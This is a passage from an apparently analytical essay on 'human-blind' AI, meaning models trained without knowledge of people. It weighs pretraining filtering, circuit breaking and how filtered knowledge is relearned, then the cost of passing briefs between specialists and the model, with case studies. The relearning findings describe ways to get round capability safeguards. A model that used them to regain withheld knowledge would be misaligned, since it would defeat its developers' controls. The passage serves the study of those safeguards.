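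This was a problem for the team because anyone who can find the dangerous text can give it to the model. But it helps the division of labour, because a clinician can put the kidney formula in the brief and expect the model to use it, even if the developers removed all such formulas from its training data. The team suggested that developers could provide withheld material only to trusted users. Specialists would be doing something similar when they add individual facts to a brief.

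The open-book result has two limits. First, the exam tested reading, because the answer was in the abstract, whereas designing a good alarm requires the model to combine facts about nurses with other knowledge. Second, the filtered models still knew ordinary biology and English, which helped them follow the abstracts. A human-blind model should be able to use "no more than two false alarms per shift", but it might get much less from "nurses silence alarms that they believe to be false", because it would have little idea of what believing something involves. The result therefore supports briefs written in technical terms more than briefs that describe people.

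The same team also tried *circuit breaking*, a further stage of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Models trained this way did badly on the subject even when they were given the answer. This improves protection against misuse, but a developer who applied circuit breaking to the subject of people would risk leaving the AI unable to use the specialists' briefs.

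Training a model on a fact changes the model permanently, whereas putting the fact in a prompt does not. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the length of a short novel, to predict such articles as well as its unfiltered counterpart. The token-filtered model needed about 230,000. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored below the unfiltered model on the weapons test after training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The results may differ because a model can relearn how medical articles are worded much faster than it can relearn what they contain. Whatever the reason, developers who want a model to stay human-blind should be careful about training it on old briefs and reviews.

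### People are in nearly all text

A list of 6,000 terms works well as a first-pass filter for medicine and weapons biology because those fields have their own vocabularies. A similar list for knowledge of people would have to include words like "want", "think", "notice", "forget" and "try", so it would flag most text.

Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because filtering is good at removing precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but bad at preventing general tendencies such as rudeness. Knowledge of people doesn't fit neatly into either group. The results of an experiment on reaction times are precise, and a filter could probably find them. But a model can learn from novels, news, emails and bug reports that people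 act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. If this explanation is right, a model trained without psychology textbooks would still learn most of what it would otherwise know about psychology.

Technical writing also contains knowledge of people. An incident report might read: "The low-battery alarm sounded at 3 a.m. The nurse assumed that the line was blocked again and silenced it. The pump stopped at 3.40." A token filter that deletes the nurse's assumption also deletes the engineering lesson, which is that the two alarms sound too similar. If the filter keeps the words "silenced it", the model learns something about what people do with alarms. Standards are a further problem because they contain facts about people that no longer mention people.

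A thorough filter would also remove far more text than anyone has removed in these experiments. Removing a tenth of the documents did little harm, but removing half the tokens made Rathi and Radford's models worse in all areas. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, given enough training, benefit even from text that developers normally discard as poor, so removing most of the corpus would very likely harm them.

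A lighter filter would depend heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes text very aggressively and the model is large enough, but doing this for text about people would again mean discarding most of the corpus. Chen and colleagues took the classifier that was most accurate on artificial test documents and used it as a second check on real ones, which gave slightly worse results than no filtering. They suggested that harmfulness is too subtle to specify in a simple prompt. It is probably no easier to specify which text is about people.

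A model can also learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Filtering out text about people would leave far more phrases about people than that.

Later stages of training may also add knowledge of people, or at least make it easier to use. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes earlier research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In that research, models trained to follow instructions outperformed children on a series of theory-of-mind tasks, while models with only pretraining did not. A developer who filtered the pretraining text and then trained the model on human ratings could undo some of the filtering's effect. This is a practical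 reason for Kumar and Garrabrant's rule against learning from human approval.

The same review proposes a future experiment to test which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind. A brief search of preprints found no study that filtered out psychology, social reasoning or descriptions of people, though it could easily have missed one.

### Starting with technical data only

A developer could train only on material that says little about people, instead of removing people from general text. This approach is closer to Hubinger's STEM AI, and some evidence suggests that it can produce considerable skill in narrow areas.

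Like AlphaFold, protein language models learn from amino acid sequences rather than ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes removing viral proteins from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model of this type. After further training on the same laboratory data, the filtered model was worse at ranking viral proteins than an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The gap was 0.063 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 1. For other proteins it was 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Filtering can therefore be selective within a purely scientific model, but such a model can't read a design brief.

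Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, came closer to a general technical model. To find out how much pretraining contributes, they skipped it and trained models from scratch on worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. They did not discuss human-blindness. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 51% of the problems in a competitive programming benchmark, compared with 60% for the same kind of model with ordinary pretraining. In competition mathematics, the scores were 29% and 45%.

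These results are impressive for models trained without ordinary text, but models trained on either mathematics or programming were poor at the other. Models with ordinary pretraining had the same problem when their later training covered only one subject. An AI that designs pumps would presumably need separate training material for mechanics, electronics, fluids and software, and much of the available material consists of documents written by people about products for people. Hassid and colleagues point out that mathematics and programming favour their method because these subjects require little knowledge of the world.

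Even this training data contained some information about people. Competition problems often describe someone walking to a shop or playing a game. Other language models, trained on human text, often write the worked solutions in such datasets.

Hassid and colleagues then trained some models first on ten billion tokens of general web text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount. In competition mathematics, this raised the largest model's score from 29% to 42%, most of the way to 45%. That much ordinary web text would certainly also teach a model something about people. The researchers think the text helped mainly by teaching basic language and giving the model a better starting point, since it wasn't chosen for its mathematics. If so, text with few people in it might work almost as well, but they didn't test that.

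The missing experiment would be fairly cheap by the standards of AI research, since Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on eight GPUs. Researchers could use the same method to remove every passage that attributes a belief, wish or intention to a person. They could then compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one on theory-of-mind questions, pure engineering problems, and engineering problems that involve a user. The models would need at least 1.8 billion parameters, because Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did too badly on exams to show whether filtering had made any difference. Success at this scale would not establish that the method works on current leading models, which are far larger, because Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from the few examples that slip through.

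## The cost of passing work between model and specialists

Suppose a developer has trained a human-blind model that is good at engineering. On every project, specialists still have to write a brief, read the candidate designs, and repeat both steps until they accept one. The *interface cost* is the work this takes. Clients and human engineers also spend time explaining things to each other, so only part of the cost comes from using a human-blind model.

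### Where to divide a project

The same project can need a lot of exchange or very little, depending on how its managers divide it. Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, called this choice *task partitioning*. His 1990 paper, *Task Partitioning*, defined the interdependence of two tasks as the probability that doing one to specification will require related problem-solving in the other.

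Von Hippel's main example is an aircraft designed by two firms. If one firm designs the body and the other the engine, each can do most of its work alone. If one designs the front half of both and the other the back half, many decisions about the shape of the front will force changes at the back, because the aerodynamics of the two halves depend on each other. Both arrangements cover the whole aircraft, but he expected engineers to reject the second as impossible.

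A single message is sometimes enough. If the customer wants software that works with a particular printer, the marketing department can tell the programmers, who can then start work. But if the customer wants more memory and doesn't know that this will make the computer slower, marketing and the programmers have to discuss what the customer would give up.

For an infusion pump, the model can design the motor and battery with few further questions once the brief states the flow rate, accuracy, permitted noise and battery life. It needs to ask more about the alarms, because nurses' responses depend on how the alarms are designed.

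Von Hippel suggested that managers can deal with interdependence by redrawing the tasks so that less has to cross the boundary between them, or by making the boundary easier to cross. Using a human-blind model restricts the first option, because safety researchers have drawn the boundary according to what would be dangerous for the model to know. The specialists can't give the model the behavioural half of the alarm problem, but they can take on some of the technical work, designing the alarms themselves and leaving the model the mechanism and the electronics. Less then has to pass between them, but the model also contributes less.

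Von Hippel supported his argument mostly with examples, and he wrote that researchers still had to measure how much partitioning affects efficiency.

### Why the specialists' knowledge is hard to move

Von Hippel's second idea is the stickiness of information. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information. Software written for mathematicians who study fractals is of little use to an artist who wants to make fractal pictures, unless somebody adapts it or the artist learns some mathematics.

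A human engineer who reads "nurses are often interrupted while programming the pump" can work out several design changes, but specialists have to work them out for a human-blind model. So a developer who filters knowledge of people out of the training data makes much of what the specialists know harder to transfer to the model.

Some of that knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning people can use it but can't fully state it. Von Hippel takes this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that skilled people follow rules they don't know they are following. Swimmers keep afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely, though most probably don't know it. Medical experts are generally unaware of the rules they use to reach a diagnosis. An ergonomist may likewise see at a glance that a control panel will cause trouble but need an hour to explain why.

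According to Polanyi, an art that nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. The model mostly can't learn this way, because if it learned by watching ergonomists and nurses at work, it would no longer be human-blind.

Even knowledge that is easy to state can be sticky because there is so much of it. One scientist, discussing copies of a gravity-wave detector, imagined that the original builder might forget to mention that his technician always weighs down the transducers with a physics journal. The fact would take seconds to pass on, but nobody would know that it mattered. A hospital ward has many facts like this, such as the gloves that the ergonomist left out of the brief in an earlier example.

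Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre found the same difficulty in 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. The development lab and the factory were two to three hours apart by car. To diagnose a failure, engineers moved the work between the two sites about twice on average, and as many as seven times. No single fact from the factory was very hard to send to the lab, but the engineers couldn't tell which facts the lab needed until they had tried things out on site. The alternative to moving the work was to describe practically the whole factory to the lab.

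Passing briefs and designs back and forth takes less effort than transferring all the knowledge behind them, provided the briefs and designs are easier to transfer than that knowledge. An artist can order paint of an exact green without explaining the picture, and the manufacturer can supply it without explaining the chemistry. Similarly, one side can send a good brief without explaining all the knowledge behind it, and the other can return a candidate design without explaining how it was produced.

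Candidate designs also help the specialists discover what they know. In *rapid prototyping*, software developers give users a rough working version within weeks, and the users clarify their needs by trying it, drawing partly on tacit knowledge. A Danish bakery worked in a similar way when a British supermarket chain wanted a cake for a kind of party unknown in Denmark. The bakery sent five versions over three months, and the chain's test kitchen baked and tasted each one, so nobody had to write a general account of what British parties require. Similarly, a nurse holding a mock-up of a pump can reject a key before she or anyone else can say what is wrong with it.

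The cost of passing on know-how varies widely. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 projects in which firms transferred technology to another country. This cost, which excludes equipment and blueprints, averaged 19% of the project's total and ranged from 2% to 59%. Both sides were people and cooperated fully, so these figures give only a rough idea of what specialists and a model would face.

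### A simple estimate

The interface cost of a project is roughly:

cost = rounds × (briefing + review) + final testing

In a hypothetical example, a pump design needs six rounds, each requiring three specialist days of briefing and five of review. The six rounds take 48 specialist days, however fast the model is. If final testing with nurses takes another 20, the total is 68.

The model's speed affects only how long the specialists wait. The table shows the same invented project if the model normally takes one day per round and the specialists do no other work while they wait.

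| Change to the project | Specialist days | Length of project (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 74 |
| The model answers instantly | 68 | 68 |
| One round fewer | 60 | 65 |
| Review takes three days instead of five | 56 | 62 |
| Briefing takes six days, but three rounds are enough | 53 | 56 |

Making the model infinitely fast saves less time than removing a single round. It could add time, since a fast model can return fifty candidates as easily as two, and someone has to read them. Real rounds are also less uniform than in the formula. The first brief probably takes the longest, and a failure in final testing can send everyone back to the beginning. The formula also leaves out the risks that rounds leak information about people to the model and that even a long series of them misses the best design.

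The last row of the table depends on the assumption that a longer brief can replace rounds, which may be false. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested something close to it. They built an AI agent that schedules school start times and had it work with 436 simulated stakeholders, such as parents, principals and transport coordinators. A language model played each stakeholder, with a fixed scoring rule that the agent couldn't see. The agent had to give each of ten schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 possible schedules.

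After a single exchange, the agent found the best schedule for 16.7% of the stakeholders. When the researchers told the stakeholders to share everything relevant at the start, the figure rose to 26.3%. In conversations of up to 20 turns, it reached 65.1%. According to the researchers, the stakeholders often didn't mention a preference until a proposal violated it. For example, a stakeholder might ask for a later start, see that too many students would arrive at the same time, and only then object to the crowding.

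Two results of the experiment bear on how specialists should write. When stakeholders shared everything at once, the success rate was 33.5% for those who described their wishes in measurable terms and 19.3% for those who described them vaguely. In conversations, vague stakeholders did much better when they could see which of their preferences a schedule met (69.7%) than when they could see only whether it was the best possible (44.0%). A reviewer who explains what is wrong with a candidate design will probably need fewer rounds than one who only rejects it.

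These percentages aren't forecasts for real projects. The simulated stakeholders had a tool that showed them when a schedule could not be improved, but nurses have no such tool. A conversation also gives the agent more attempts, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than better understanding.

The scheduling agent in this experiment ran on GPT-4.1, an unrestricted model whose training presumably covered a good deal about parents and early mornings. It still failed in most single exchanges. An unrestricted model would therefore not eliminate the rounds, because many of them happen when people discover what they want. The extra rounds with a human-blind model come from things that an unrestricted model would have inferred, and nobody has measured how many there are.

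### Human-factors staff and design engineers

Ergonomists already pass work back and forth with engineers who know less about people than they do. For *A participant-observer study of ergonomics in engineering design* (2000), Catherine Burns and Kim Vicente spent four months as participant observers on a large project to design the control room of a nuclear power plant. They reported that ergonomists and designers had to negotiate a changing web of constraints from many sources.

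An extract from their paper, posted online as *Design tasks* (2012), gives examples. Most of the plant's sensors and signals already existed, earlier decisions had fixed how much of the plant ran automatically, and the control room had to fit a space whose walls and doors were already in place. The engineers often had only drawings to work from. A drawing might show a stream of feedwater but not its purpose, which the engineers then had to infer.

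Burns and Vicente concluded that the best ergonomic design for one part may not be the best for the whole, and that ergonomists can improve their solutions by understanding the other designers' goals. This is a problem when the two sides communicate through briefs. As with the road engineers' stopping distance, a human-blind model will treat a minimum key spacing as absolute, whereas a human engineer might suggest a raised guard around the key instead.

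The specialists could recover some of this negotiation by having the model calculate what the design would gain if each requirement were relaxed. If relaxing the key spacing by five millimetres would add two hours of battery life, the ergonomist can decide whether the trade is worth making. The model can calculate that gain without information about nurses. The specialists would also want to know which requirement led to each unusual feature, so they don't have to infer its purpose from drawings as the plant's engineers did.

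Burns and Vicente also complained that firms too often bring in ergonomists only to evaluate a finished design, when it is too late for important changes. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Charles Perrow had traced the weakness of human-factors engineers to their place in the organisation, arguing that they could advise the design engineers but had little influence over them. The division of labour would improve their position in one respect, since the specialists write the brief and decide whether to accept the result. Managers could still overrule them when a deadline approached, and if a model can produce a complete pump design overnight, any further round might look like a delay.

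Studies of other divisions of engineering work suggest that early contact between the groups can pay for itself. Von Hippel cites a report on the American construction industry, which estimated that bringing a construction specialist into the design of a $30 million project might cost $50,000 and save $1 million. He also cites a comparison of car makers, in which Japanese designers of body panels sent preliminary shapes to the designers of the pressing dies more often than American and European designers did. The die designers could then start earlier and ask for changes while these were still easy to make.

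In the same comparison, however, car makers that left more of the detailed design of components to their suppliers developed new models faster. By the study's estimate, bringing another 20% of the engineering work in-house would have added about eight months. Von Hippel suspected that outside design helps with a part such as the alternator, which has little effect on the rest of the car, but not with air ducts, which have to fit around everything else. These people were all engineers, so their experience is only indirect evidence about ergonomists and AI.

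### School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Two American cities have used optimisation software to choose school start times, with very different results. An optimisation solver contains no information about people except what its users put into the problem, so it resembles a very narrow human-blind model. Start times affect the budget because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times.

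Boston began by changing how it planned its school bus routes. Planning them by hand had taken ten people more than 3,000 hours, and a new algorithm from MIT did it in about 30 minutes, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the city took 50 buses off the road in 2017, saving almost $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. The algorithm was still in use in its third year, with staff adjusting the routes by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty (2019).

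The same researchers then worked on the start times of all 125 public schools. They did not ignore the public. The district had surveyed families and staff, and from 2016 it consulted the community about its broader values. Four main objectives emerged:

- more high school students starting after 8 a.m.;
- fewer elementary school students finishing after 4 p.m.;
- priority for schools with many special-needs students;
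- bus savings that the district could spend on classrooms.

The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms. The School Committee approved the reform unanimously in December 2017, but two weeks later the district announced it was shelving the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Arthur Delarue now teaches.

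Parents had objected to how the timetable would affect their mornings. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), and some families would have had to manage as many as three bus schedules. None of the four objectives directly limited how far a school's start time could move. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the district delayed the plan because it involved so much change and some families had protested. They added that the model could include these families' concerns as further objectives.

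The same researchers worked on bus routes and school start times for Boston's school district, but the district kept only the bus routes. Many human requirements for a route fit into a brief as fixed numbers, such as a maximum ride of one hour and a maximum walk to the stop. A start time affects work, childcare and sleep differently from family to family, and parents disagreed about the best time even within one school.

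San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help in December 2020. He describes the project with Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Lian has called the difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem in which policymakers understand the objectives but can't solve the optimisation, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the policy.

This time the researchers aimed for schedules that were good enough rather than optimal. They replaced the detailed calculation of bus routes with a simpler approximation, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They also narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand reasonable schedules and gave district officials a spreadsheet where they could tick boxes for the constraints they cared about and see the best remaining options. Officials could then run many small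 rounds themselves, without writing to the researchers and waiting for an answer.

The district had new start times for its 133 schools by April 2021 and introduced them that autumn. The new times save nearly $5.5 million a year in transport costs, according to UVA Darden. They also line up the afternoon finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools, so that teachers can train together.

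| | Boston bus routes | Boston start times | San Francisco start times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public schools | 125 | 125 | 133 |
| Annual saving | Almost $5 million | Up to $18 million (estimated) | Nearly $5.5 million |
| Outcome | Adopted in 2017 | Approved, then shelved within weeks | Adopted in 2021 |

A year after the change, most elementary school families and staff approved of it, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster based on survey responses from families, gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, only slightly above the neutral 3. African American families averaged 2.98 and Asian families 3.41. The published abstract describes a survey of about 27,000 people, but the poster counts only 6,304 responses, so the larger number may include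 people who never replied.

The researchers credit the repeated exchange for San Francisco's success. Drossman and colleagues, including Martin, say Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. Martin and Delarue worked on both projects, so this is partly an assessment of their own methods. The two cities also differed in other ways.

San Francisco had to change its school hours because a new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 by autumn 2022, whereas Boston's committee was acting by choice. San Francisco's pupils were also learning online at the time, so the new hours began when they returned to classrooms and families were already rearranging their days. Delarue called this a chance to start with a clean slate.

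Boston's troubles may have come more from politics than from the exchange between planners and solver. The Regulatory Review describes the episode as "algorithmic scapegoating", and notes that representatives of the disadvantaged groups the plan was meant to help also denounced it. An account collected by Best Practice AI criticizes how school officials explained the plan. With a single fleet of buses, starting high schools later generally means starting elementary schools earlier, and parents needed to hear that before they saw the timetable.

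Short notice is a weaker explanation. Boston's families had about nine months to prepare, and San Francisco's had less than half a year.

With only two cities, nobody can say how much of the difference the spreadsheet made, but it does show one way to make rounds quicker. UVA Darden quotes the researchers' conclusion that reducing two teams' dependence on each other matters more than making either team more productive, and that better interactive tools are a better investment than faster algorithms. Speed still mattered somewhat in their own project, because officials could hardly have explored schedules in a spreadsheet if each attempt had taken half an hour. A faster model helps when it lets specialists see the result of a change before they lose their train of thought.

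### Formal specifications and shared tools

Von Hippel observed that firms sometimes pay to make information less sticky. Makers of custom computer chips used to receive a description from the customer, design the chip, build an expensive prototype and wait for the customer to report problems. Later they built their knowledge of what the factory could produce into software that let customers design and simulate their own chips. The factory then received a finished design it could make, which eliminated most of the back-and-forth between the two companies.

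He also explained why the chip makers did the translating. Every customer needed the same knowledge about the factory but had a different application, so it was worth spending money to package that knowledge once, and the design work moved to the customers. Applied to pumps, this argument supports giving specialists a tool they can operate themselves, built on the model's engineering knowledge. An ergonomist could move a key on the screen and see at once how the change affects the battery, just as San Francisco's officials ticked a box and saw new schedules.

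Some human-factors knowledge is also worth formalising because many products need the same finger-width data and kidney formula. Fewer projects can use facts about one hospital's night shift, so specialists have less reason to spend weeks formalising them.

A *formal specification* is the most thorough way to package the requirements. It states them in a mathematical language precise enough for a computer to check whether a design meets them. "The pump must not overdose the patient" becomes a limit on the infusion rate in every state the software can reach, including the moment after a power cut. An automatic checker can then reject any candidate that breaks a stated rule, so the specialists review only the rest.

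The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned its Safeguarded AI programme around this idea. Human experts would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI system would propose a solution and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate program would check the proof, so the experts would not have to understand how the AI found its answer. ARIA wanted guarantees about powerful AI rather than an AI ignorant of people, but the same arrangement would suit a human-blind model.

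Formal specification makes reviews faster but the first brief slower to write. In the invented pump project, suppose that checking by computer cuts each review from five days to two, and that revising the specification takes one day in each of the five later rounds. The six reviews and five revisions would then take 17 days, compared with 48 days for all the work in the original rounds. Formalising the first brief therefore saves work only if it takes less than 31 days. A second pump that reuses most of the specification would take much less work.

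Some evidence suggests that structure helps even without proofs. When Drossman and colleagues gave their scheduling agent no background on the problem and no special tools, it found the best schedule for 31.4% of the simulated stakeholders. Adding background information raised this to 50.2%. It reached 65.1% when the agent also had extra processing of its solutions and a fixed set of tools instead of free-form code. One reason is that free-form code can contain modelling errors that nobody notices. The advantage shrank with newer language models.

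A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, and it assumes that the mathematical model of the world is right. If the model assumes that a nurse responds to every alarm within a minute, the computer will check the design on that assumption, even if real nurses take longer. Boston's committee had adopted something close to a formal specification, since its policy required future timetables to optimise verifiable criteria. The timetable did well on those criteria, so an automatic check against them would not have rejected a 7:15 start for children used to 9:30.

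## When technical choices and human responses depend on each other

Specialists can't settle some numbers in a brief, such as the pump's false-alarm limit, before they have a design, because the best technical choice depends on how people respond, and their response depends on the technical choice. This mutual dependence is called *coupling*. Road design and driver behavior are coupled in the same way. There is no coupling when the dependence runs in only one direction, as when the right dose depends on a patient's kidneys.

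### The algebra of a divided project

Suppose the total cost of a design is

cost = f(x) + g(h)

where x is the technical choice and h is the choice on the human side, such as how much training users get. If x and h have separate constraints, the cheapest x is the same whatever h is. The model can minimise f while the specialists minimise g, and the two results together make the best overall design. Neither side has to tell the other anything.

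This stops working when a constraint involves both choices. Let x be the protection that engineers build into a machine and y the protection that comes from training, where neither can be negative. Each cost rises with the square of the amount, because the first safeguards are cheap and later ones are expensive. A regulator requires at least two units of protection in total:

minimise x² + y², subject to x + y ≥ 2

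Say the project starts with all the protection in the machine, at (2, 0), which costs 4. The engineers can't remove any protection without breaking the rule. The trainers could add training, but that only raises the cost while x stays at 2. Neither side can improve the design alone, although (1, 1) also satisfies the rule and costs 2.

Taking turns doesn't help. When the trainers supply 0.5 and the engineers supply 1.5, each group is already making its best choice given the other's. The same is true at every point on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the project stays wherever it starts, and more rounds would only use up specialist time.

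The two sides can move away from a bad split such as (2, 0) if they exchange marginal costs as well as designs. At (2, 0), the last bit of engineering costs 4 per unit (the slope of x² is 2x), while the first bit of training costs almost nothing. Anyone who sees both figures will move protection from the machine to the training until the marginal costs are equal, at (1, 1). A project manager could also offer a price of 2 per unit of protection and let each side decide how much to supply. The engineers would maximise 2x − x², the trainers 2y − y², and both would choose 1. If the manager didn't know the right price, she could raise it when the total fell short and lower it when there was too much. A human-blind model could take part without any information about training, as long as somebody knows that the constraint exists.

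A shared term in the cost is sometimes easier to deal with. Suppose each side would choose one unit if left alone, but every unit of built-in protection makes the machine harder to teach:

cost = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + xy

If both sides ignore the last term, each chooses 1 and the cost is 1. The minimum cost is 2/3, when x and y are both 2/3. The two sides can get close to this quickly by taking turns. If the engineers stay at 1, the trainers do best at 0.5, and the cost falls to 0.75. The engineers then move to 0.75 and the trainers to 0.625, which lowers the cost to about 0.67. Taking turns can therefore solve some coupled problems, but only if each side knows how the shared term affects it and the cost is smooth with a single low point.

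In most projects, the specialists don't get to choose h. People respond to the design in their own way, and the response is some function h = r(x). If F is how well the whole system works, the effect of a small change in the design is

dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂h) × r′(x)

Here ∂F/∂x is the direct technical effect, with people behaving as before. The rest is the coupling, which is how much the result depends on what people do, multiplied by how much the change alters what they do. A model that treats h as fixed calculates only the direct effect.

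In a hypothetical example, a pump alarm detects 90% of blocked lines and nurses respond to 95% of its warnings, so 85.5% of blockages get a response. The model then makes the alarm more sensitive, so that it detects 91%. If the model assumes that nurses will still respond to 95% of warnings, it will calculate an improvement, with about 86.5% of blockages getting a response. But if the extra false alarms reduce the nurses' response to 93%, the share falls to 84.6%, slightly worse than before the change.

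In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon called systems "nearly decomposable" when the links between their parts are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it, but only in an aggregate way. One of his examples was a well-insulated building divided into rooms, with thin partitions inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room long before they even out across the building.

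Dividing the work is plausible because most of an infusion pump is nearly decomposable. But in Simon's account, the parts of such a system can take time to noticeably affect each other. An afternoon with a mock-up is too short for false alarms to change nurses' habits, so it can make a coupled problem look like two separate ones.

### A better mask that protects less

Respirators give a simple numerical example. A respirator's *protection factor* (PF) is the concentration of a contaminant outside the mask divided by the concentration inside it. US workplace rules assign a factor of 50 to an ordinary full-face mask with filters, and 1000 to one with a continuous flow of clean air through a hose. An engineer would say the hose mask is twenty times better.

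Workers take masks off to talk, to cool down or to scratch. If w is the share of the time in contaminated air that a worker wears the mask, then

effective protection = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/PF)

The worker breathes unfiltered air for a fraction 1 − w of the time, and air with 1/PF of the contamination for the rest. The table gives the results for two invented wearing times.

| Mask | Worn 90% of the time | Worn 99% of the time |
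| --- | --- | --- |
| PF 50 | 8.5 | 33.6 |
| PF 1000 | 9.9 | 91.0 |

If workers wear either mask for the same share of the shift, the hose mask protects them better. But if the hose gets in the way, so that they wear that mask 90% of the time and the lighter one 99%, the lighter mask gives more than three times as much protection (33.6 against 9.9). Improving the hose mask further would then help very little, because even a perfect mask can't give more than 10 if the worker breathes unfiltered air for a tenth of the shift.

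A small difference in how long workers wear each mask is enough to reverse the choice. If they would wear the lighter mask 99% of the time, they would have to wear the hose mask about 97.1% of the time to get the same protection. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 14 minutes without the hose mask, compared with 5 minutes without the lighter one. The extra nine minutes a day cancel the hose mask's twentyfold advantage in protection factor.

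The formula assumes that the air is equally contaminated whether the mask is on or off. Workers may well take masks off in cleaner places. If the air there is only a tenth as contaminated, the worker with the hose mask inhales about half as much contaminant as the worker with the lighter one, even at the original wearing times. If the air is less than about a fifth as contaminated when masks come off, the hose mask is the better choice. Workers might also remove masks in dirtier air, for example to shout instructions beside the dustiest machine. A safety officer would therefore have to record when masks come off and how contaminated the air is then.

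A human-blind model will return the hose mask if the brief is "maximise the protection factor". It will do the same if the brief includes the formula but gives one value of w for every design. It can make the right choice only if the brief includes a separate wearing time for each mask, or a function that predicts wearing time from weight, heat and breathing effort.

### Warehouse workers and the algorithm's boxes

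An experiment in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba measured how much an optimisation can gain from including people's responses. Alibaba used an algorithm that told workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. Like most such algorithms, it was designed to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to a summary by Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, workers switched to a larger box in about three-quarters of these cases, and packing took 50% longer when they switched.

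The researchers suggested two reasons. Sometimes workers had a better solution, based on information that the algorithm lacked. At other times, the instructions were so complicated that workers were unwilling or unable to follow them exactly. An order with many items or odd shapes might fit into the small box in theory, but only if the worker packed everything exactly as the algorithm specified.

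The researchers then built a second algorithm that used machine learning to predict which orders workers were likely to pack in a larger box. For these "targeted" packages, it prescribed a larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm for two weeks in August and September 2018. The experiment included 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School of Management's abstract of the paper.

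Among targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new algorithm used more cardboard, but the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year.

Packing time is the more informative of the two results, because the drop in switching is partly automatic. A worker who already has the larger box has less reason to ask for one. Less switching probably doesn't account for the whole time saving. If a switch really makes packing take 50% longer, a drop of 5.7 percentage points would reduce average packing time by only about 2.5%. A roomier box may also save time for workers who would otherwise have struggled to pack the small one.

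This is direct evidence for including worker behaviour in the optimisation, because the researchers assigned orders to the two groups at random, and both groups went through the same warehouses in the same weeks. The old algorithm was good at minimising wasted space, as its designers intended, but it assumed that workers would follow its instructions, so for some orders it chose the wrong box. A faster or more capable version would have fitted the items even more tightly, and might have made the instructions harder to follow.

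On the other hand, the new algorithm contained only a small human model, which predicted a single action and needed no information about boredom or frustration. A specialist could have built this predictor separately and given it to a human-blind model as a function that returns the expected packing time for any order and box. Alibaba also had data that most designers lack, because its workers pack enormous numbers of similar boxes and the company records what they do. The makers of a new infusion pump have no such records before anyone has used it.

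When workers know better than the algorithm, predicting their behaviour is useful, but finding out what they know would be more useful. If they use another box because a coat can be squashed, the brief should list which items are soft, a technical fact that a human-blind model can use. In another project that Imdahl describes, software handled the routine orders and left the rest to human planners. The planners changed 5.9% of the orders left to them, and 47% of the changes were improvements. So when people depart from instructions, the designers have to find out whether the instructions are bad, the person is wrong, or the task is too complicated.

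Designers of decision aids also tend to concentrate on predicting outcomes and don't explicitly model how a recommendation changes the human decision, according to *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024). McLaughlin and Spiess find this particularly worrying because algorithmic assistants have repeatedly failed to improve people's decisions.

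### The Boeing 737 MAX

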